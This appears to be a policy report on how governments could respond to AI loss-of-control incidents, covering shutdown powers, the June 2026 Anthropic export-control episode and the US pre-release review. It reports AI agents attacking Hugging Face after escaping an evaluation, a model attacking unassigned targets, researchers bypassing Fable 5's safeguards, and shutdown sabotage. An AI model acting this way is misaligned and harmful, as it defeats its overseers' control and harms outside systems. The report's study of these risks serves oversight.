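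**United States.** Most of the legal duties come from state law. Besides the incident reports described earlier, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that applies before a model is released, although the developer writes the assessment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

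California's normal 15-day reporting deadline is too slow for an emergency. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI, which discovered its role on July 20, could have reported it as late as August 4, about three weeks after the attack ended. A longer deadline does give a company time to work out what happened, which makes the report more useful for preventing the next incident. The law's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines both start only when the company discovers the problem, so neither would help with an agent nobody has noticed.

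California's attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks the law, but SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services switch a model off. An opinion column in The Progressive slightly overstates the problem when it complains that no government body can act on California's reports, but it is right about the main point. At the federal level, CNAS considers the Trump administration's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but only a high-level blueprint, with open questions about who has the authority to carry it out.

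**European Union.** The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three Western governments. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

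These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record to judge them on. They are also better suited to regulating a product on the market than to dealing with an escaped agent. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the model runs on American servers, the Commission can threaten the company's European business but can't send anyone to turn off the machines.

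**United Kingdom.** UK AISI can find dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model, as its September tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. But Britain has no frontier AI statute, so companies decide what to give the institute. If a test revealed dangerous behaviour, the institute could warn the company, ministers and allied governments, but it couldn't order the company to stop. Ministers might try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations in a serious emergency, but they would still have little control over a model running abroad.

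**China** has gone furthest in naming AI in its emergency planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. TC260, a national standards committee, drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service in serious cases.

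China may be less prepared than its documents suggest. A guide for providers of AI services may not help much with an agent that escapes during internal research, and naming a threat in a plan doesn't mean that anyone has practised the response. Still, China has a plan that treats AI as a possible cause of an emergency, which the participants in RAND's exercise wanted and didn't have.

None of these governments could handle a cross-border incident alone. All four groups in the RAND exercise wanted a back channel to China, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests preparing response protocols that existing international bodies could activate without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

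### The June 2026 shutdown

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline once, though out of concern about misuse rather than loss of control. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

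*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

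**Legal basis.** Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations let the department privately notify a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports need a licence. The provision Lutnick used covers exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had sent such letters before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

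It is also doubtful that letting someone use a hosted model is an export, since the user only exchanges text with the model and the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 put remote access to cloud software outside export controls, and that Congress is considering a bill to bring it within them. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could extract part of the technology through distillation, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, which the rules on releasing technology to foreign nationals exclude.

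In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked what evidence the department had, whether it had consulted other agencies as the act requires, and who would decide when to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that orders issued by letter didn't require one. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the model's risks itself.

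A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Sources give both 18 and 19 days because the controls lasted 18 days and the public was without Fable 5 for 19.

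Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

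It isn't clear that the original danger justified all this. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. It also says that government testers considered both its old and its new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic isn't neutral, but the letter to the company gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little evidence to compare with these claims.

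**Effect on users.** Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome lost access partway through a development workflow and found Anthropic's older models much less accurate at the task. The shutdown also cut off organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, and customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Shutting down a model that had run hospital or banking systems for a year could do far more damage.

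The government acted quickly, and Anthropic complied the same day despite objecting. Kessler drew some comfort from this, telling the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate. But much of the rest looks improvised. The warning came from another company, reportedly through a cabinet secretary with no formal role in testing models. The legal theory was new, and nobody had published criteria for lifting the order. Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and cites the episode in support of his bill.

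The order also restricted only foreign nationals, so it wasn't really a shutdown order. Americans lost access to both models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that already checked nationality could have kept serving US customers. American employees at Anthropic could apparently have kept running the models internally. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would therefore probably not have required it to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

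### Proposed powers to switch a model off

The bill that Lieu introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would replace this workaround with a dedicated power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. By default, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

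The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after incidents such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The Secretary would act through CISA's director and consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review.

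The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could cover the 2026 Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches that year, which all began in evaluations. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being a test once it reaches somebody else's computers, but the bill doesn't clearly say so. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

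The default definition also seems to require that the company sell access to the system, so an unreleased model might fall outside the bill even if its developer earns billions from other models. The department might be able to fix this by rule, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. Congress could fix both problems more securely by covering internal models and any test that affects outside systems.

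An expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom proposes a somewhat tougher approach. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), companies would have to prove that their shutdown mechanism works, the state could order a dangerous model shut down, and state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers. Requiring proof in advance is better than only requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, because it could reveal a faulty mechanism before an emergency. Continuous auditing could also give officials earlier warning than a report 15 days after discovery.

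**Copies may run elsewhere.** A company's off-switch works only on machines the company controls. It can't stop a model run elsewhere from published or stolen weights, or an agent that has copied itself to other networks. This limit is serious, and the second turn of RAND's exercise shows what it might mean at the extreme, but it is mainly a reason to act early. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a stray copy can't run at full scale just anywhere, and most escapes would presumably start on a company's own servers. A working off-switch could end many of them there if someone notices in time.

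**Critical services may depend on the model.** Officials might hesitate to switch off a system that helps run a hospital or power grid, and they could be right to. Under the bill, the department would consider this risk, along with milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its work to a backup system or an earlier version. This is a clear advantage over the June order. However, the bill mostly binds AI companies, and a hospital that had never practised working without the model could still be in trouble. Customers would therefore have to do some of the preparation themselves.

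**The government may abuse the power.** An administration with a general power to shut down AI systems could use it to punish a critic or favour a competitor. The June episode makes this objection hard to dismiss. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called the company's chief executive a liar. Rasser says some people would call the June order retaliation, although his own argument doesn't depend on that.

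The bill has some protections against this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, and the department would have to report to Congress. However, none of these steps would automatically suspend the order. Non-public information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These rules are still better than what Anthropic had in June, when it received a letter with no stated criteria for getting its models back.

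Critics of such powers worry, with good reason, about the definition of an incident, which includes a system pursuing, outside testing, any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Agents overstep their instructions often enough that a hostile official could probably find an example at any major company. Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with safeguards against political and industry pressure. But Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, which makes such safeguards harder to provide. She would put specific duties and firm deadlines in the statute itself. For a shutdown power, this would mean replacing the unintended-goal trigger with a much narrower one, such as evidence that the system is resisting its operators or attacking outside networks.

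## How the US federal review of new models works

Federal review takes place while the developer can still fix a model or delay its release, whereas the shutdown powers in Lieu's bill would apply after something has gone wrong. The review has two overlapping parts, both voluntary for companies. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had agreements with individual companies since 2024. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second process, led mainly by national security agencies, for models with unusually strong hacking abilities.

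### The 2023 order and the testing agreements

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need permission to release a model. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

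The testing centre survived. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* says the centre's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were made in August 2024. Those agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on May 5, 2026, it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

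According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the centre test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research with the company. The centre can run tests in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements let the company decide whether to use the findings to improve its product.

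The centre's count of more than 40 completed evaluations also comes from this announcement. The count seems to include evaluations done both before and after release. NIST doesn't break it down by date or company, so readers can't tell from it what share of new models had a federal test before launch.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026 that Scale AI developed with the centre, gives some idea of what the centre's tests involve. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as synthesis procedures, where the same answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions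 private because scores would be inflated if developers trained models on them. DualChem tests for misuse by measuring how much a model helps a human user, so it wouldn't reveal much about loss of control.

### The draft of May 2026

Alarm about hacking led to Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) cites their arrival as the reason an administration hostile to AI regulation changed course.

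Officials disagreed about how far the executive order should go. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites anonymous Politico sources who described three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models, and the final order largely follows their approach.

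Trump planned to sign a draft order on May 21 that would have given federal testers up to 90 days with each new model before the company gave it to partners. He dropped the draft after talking to Sacks, and on June 2 he signed a version that allows up to 30 days. LaCasse found no other significant difference between the two.

Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations for a launch without delaying it. He added that, according to the lawyers who draft such orders, the 30 days are calendar days. That leaves the testers about 21 working days. Anthropic called the order an important step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right".

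### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, puts the departments of the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge. They must consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The testing centre is part of NIST, so its formal role in the new process is only advisory, even though it holds the existing agreements with developers.

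Section 3(a) has these agencies develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define either phrase any further. A company could work out from its training plans whether a model would count under Biden's order, but it has to ask the government whether one counts under Trump's. Sacks wrote that the process should catch only a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not every new version number, but the order contains no such limit.

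The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department as appropriate. The director therefore both sets the standard and applies it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

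The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. The order also has no criterion for whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down. The benchmark tests only what a model can do, but it has some bearing on loss of control because an agent trying to escape its developer's network would need many of the skills it measures.

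Under Section 3(b), a developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only ten days would still comply. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Testers could presumably keep working between the two releases if the developer let them, but the order doesn't provide for it.

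The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Section 3 leaves the details of these conditions to the agencies, including how they would protect a model's weights if developers shared them. In return, developers may face what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, its training data and the developer's own red-teaming.

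The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, so that defenders get a head start on attackers. Section 2 of the order supports this by directing Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to confirm newly found flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

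Section 3(c) bars mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. Nothing else in section 3 sets a pass mark or gives an official the power to reject a model. If testers found something alarming on the 29th day, they could tell the developer, but they would need a different legal power to delay the release. The Commerce Department used one such power, export controls, against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Partly for this reason, the review may be less voluntary than section 3(c) suggests. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly mandatory in practice.

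A separate document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, comes closer to a rule about control. Trump issued it on June 5, and it tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies only to systems the government uses, and doesn't require a developer to show that a model is controllable before releasing it to anyone else.

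### The August framework

The agencies had until August 1 to turn section 3 into a working procedure. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House announced on August 3 that they had met the deadline, but it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios reporting cited by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. An official said the administration was also working with many other companies. The White House arranged to discuss the framework with industry the day after the announcement.

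Developers and researchers who need the criteria for their work can see them, but officials don't plan to publish them. One official told Axios that even unclassified parts might not be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. In October the Federation of American Scientists noted that there were no public criteria for covered models or trusted partners.

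The order and the reporting on the framework together give this picture of the process:

| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a model is covered | Developer | Only what the developer announces |
| Measuring its cyber capabilities | Agencies named in the order | **Not public** (classified process) |
| Designating it as covered | NSA director | **Threshold not public** |
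| Testing it before release to partners | Federal agencies | The 30-day limit; **methods not public** |
| Choosing the partners | Developer and government | **Criteria not public** |
| Releasing it to partners, then more widely | Developer | Whatever the developer announces |

### Following a model through the review

No model has a complete public record of these steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is probably the best-documented case. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre, and the model's two-week restricted rollout resembles the last step in the table.

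The earlier steps are much harder to reconstruct. GPT-5.6's restricted rollout seems to have ended before the agencies finished the framework, so OpenAI and the government were presumably relying on the order's outline and their existing agreement. The rollout also doesn't show that the NSA's director had designated GPT-5.6 as covered, because a company can stage a release for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos before the order existed.

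Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, too soon for a 30-day review under the new rules. The release therefore gives no evidence about the order's process, though it gives a little more about testing. Government testers examined the model's safeguards at some point, but the public knows this from Anthropic, not from a federal report.

The detailed government results for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, came from UK AISI's September tests. By then the American centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story republished by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders can therefore use British figures to compare Astra's behaviour with GPT-5.6's, but they can't tell whether American testers found the same thing or what those testers told OpenAI.

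### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, relies more on checks within the companies, which NDTV Profit lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They committed to internal evaluations of their models, independent external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

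None of this is legally enforceable. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", so a company could drop its outside auditor without breaking any law. It could be liable under ordinary consumer or securities law for false public statements about an audit, but those laws don't require the audit.

The accord and the testing agreements cover somewhat different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but isn't one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five companies known to have testing agreements in May. The accord might also allow earlier review, since an auditor could examine a model during training or internal use, before the 30-day window opens, but only if the company gave the auditor that access.

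Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" naming order, Executive Order 14434, on the same day. According to TechRadar, the new term for now covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the name change doesn't alter which models the review covers. The order gave officials 60 days, until November 28, to develop a possible new definition.

### The Super Intelligence Force

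Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 as a follow-up to the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, names three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group therefore includes people from all three camps in the argument over the May draft.

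The Force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should have in overseeing it. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The work can continue after that, or move to a permanent agency. Trump also wants the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

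Another of the Force's tasks bears more directly on loss of control. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, including under its existing powers. This is the part of the system that would matter in the Saturday night scenario described earlier, when someone at the company has to decide whether to call. The Force could recommend a single number to call and a standard reporting form. A duty to report would be harder to create under existing powers and would probably need an act of Congress.

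Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of AI risks. Clayton said he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high". Both remarks suggest that the Force is more likely to adjust the voluntary system than to propose replacing it, although it could still recommend something stronger in its report.

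The visible results so far are mostly organisational. In November the White House told the Associated Press (AP) that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a separate report on risks. Two former officials told the AP that staff at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which could eventually change who directs the tests.

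The Justice Department has set up a counterpart, the DOJ Super Intelligence Task Force, through a memorandum dated October 13 and announced on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, and write guidance on prosecutions and judging companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors may have to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges.

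Its targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. This extends section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which made AI-assisted computer crime a priority for prosecutors. Both are aimed at misuse. They would be hard to apply to an agent that broke into another company's network without being told to, because the main federal hacking offences generally require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally.

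## Why critics say the federal review is too thin

Prosecutors would struggle with an agent that acted on nobody's orders, so a lot depends on the government catching a dangerous model before release. Many critics doubt that the current review would do so. Kornbluh calls it "clearly not rigorous enough for the growing dangers". The critics' various complaints amount to an argument with five premises:

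1. Companies take part only if they choose to.
2. A model's hacking ability triggers the review, whether or not people could lose control of it.
3. The government keeps the criteria and the results secret.
4. The main civilian testing body is too small and isn't independent.
5. No finding obliges anyone to delay a release.

The critics conclude that the review offers little protection against loss of control. Each of their premises supports this separately, so someone could reject one or two and still agree. But fixing only one of the weaknesses they identify might not achieve much. If Congress made testing mandatory and changed nothing else, a company could submit a model, learn that it was dangerous, and release it anyway.

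### Companies choose whether to take part

Under the order, a developer decides whether to ask if its model is covered, whether to hand the model over, and for how many of the 30 days. The order doesn't require a company to disclose whether it took part, so outsiders might not notice the gaps in coverage that the Congressional Research Service has warned about.

Several lawyers and analysts think the word "voluntary" is misleading. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, such as classified benchmarks run by the NSA. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Mondaq notes that a company that stays out risks closer national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June shutdown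 of Anthropic's models probably made that risk clearer to companies.

This kind of pressure may get a company to take part, but it doesn't settle what the company provides. A developer that wants good relations with the White House can still keep the testers' access short. Pressure also works less well on companies the White House doesn't usually deal with. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out in August that companies the White House hadn't briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme they couldn't read. The first premise is therefore true in law but only partly true in practice. The leading American developers probably won't refuse to take part, but they have a lot of say over the terms.

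### Hacking ability is the trigger

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from cyberattacks. Loss of control is mostly a safety problem in this sense, and the order does not assign anyone to look for it.

A defender of the order could reply that a threshold based on hacking ability still covers roughly the right models, since a model usually needs hacking skill to escape. The order also doesn't prevent testers from studying how a covered model behaves.

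This reply works fairly well for the escapes seen so far, but a model's ability to hack is different from its tendency to overstep instructions. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can complete an attack when told to. UK AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. Two models with the same benchmark score could differ widely on the second measure, which bears more directly on control. A model could also sabotage safety research or mislead its operators without breaking into anything.

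If loss of control is the main concern, this is the most damaging of the five premises. Even if Congress fixed the problems the other four describe, the testers would still have no instruction to look for loss of control.

### The criteria and results are secret

In August, officials distinguished the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the unclassified framework document, according to Constantin. A White House spokesperson defended keeping the document private, saying that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

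Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. The two sides struck an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the nonprofit narrowed its request. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's letter and its index of the 60 withheld pages:

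- The framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That appears to conflict with what officials said in August, though they may have classified the document since, or part of it may always have been classified. No court had ruled on the exemptions when Bot Mutiny published its account on November 6.

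According to the dates in the index, officials were already clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before they finished the written framework. One of the 28 messages is a Commerce Department letter, possibly the one of June 26 that partly restored Mythos 5. Some of the messages may therefore concern the export controls on Anthropic and contain little about how the review works.

The administration has a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. If a company knew the test questions and the exact threshold, it could train its model on the questions or keep the model's score just below the threshold. Publishing details of the software flaws a model found would help attackers. The government also argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

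De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she points out that export controls have long made the rules public while keeping assessment methods secret. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered controls, so companies could work out their obligations. An AI equivalent could name the kinds of cyber capability that make a model covered. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

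UK AISI has shown that a government body can publish a worrying result without revealing the test. The need to protect the tests justifies withholding the benchmark questions and perhaps the precise threshold, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of reviews that have taken place.

### The testing centre is small and close to the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to an AP story carried by ABC News. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two US figures differ mostly because Transformer includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both sets of figures put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

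The gap seems to affect what the two bodies produce. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. The American centre's findings may have stayed confidential, so this doesn't prove that it found nothing.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer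 described as the centre's head of AI safety, was on OpenAI's board by late November, according to Kornbluh.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the AP found in November that the centre still wasn't publishing its research. The halt may not cover everything, since the centre lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and Scale AI has published DualChem. But the assessments of unreleased American models, which matter most here, are not public.

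The White House has meanwhile tied the centre more closely to itself. In October, CNA carried a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office. Critics quoted in the AP story fear that political staff could change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

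Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can argue that independence is of little use to a testing body if officials don't consult it, and the June shutdown gives them some evidence. Transformer reports that the centre had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official also attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

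But being able to influence the president's advisers does not make the American centre free to contradict them. Cairncross, who would supervise the three officials, is among those who halted publication. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes results that embarrass major companies. Working near the White House might therefore do the American centre more good than harm if it could publish without asking permission. At present it has access to decision-makers, but there is no public record to show whether they have ignored it.

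Kornbluh contrasts the centre's $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs, 210 times as much. Some administration officials had called their plan an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The order then ruled out any such system.

The ratio shows how little Congress has so far chosen to spend on a dedicated civilian testing body for AI, but it doesn't mean the government tests each drug 210 times as thoroughly as each AI model. The FDA's money covers thousands of products, factory inspections and the monitoring of side effects, and a large share of it comes from drug company fees. CAISSI deals with a few dozen models from a handful of developers. CAISSI's budget also leaves out whatever the NSA and other agencies spend on the review.

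The more important difference is that the FDA has the legal power to keep a drug off the market, while CAISI has no such power over models. A drug company has to run trials at its own expense and convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug. That would still be true if the FDA had only $10 million, although it would work very slowly, whereas even $2.1 billion would not let CAISI delay a model. The British comparison is better evidence that the centre is underfunded, because UK AISI does much the same job on many of the same models and can't block a release either.

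### No finding obliges anyone to delay

A developer that receives an alarming result can still release the model on schedule, and nobody in the federal government has to act on the result. Transformer points out that other agencies and the companies are free to ignore CAISI's advice, however good the centre's staff are.

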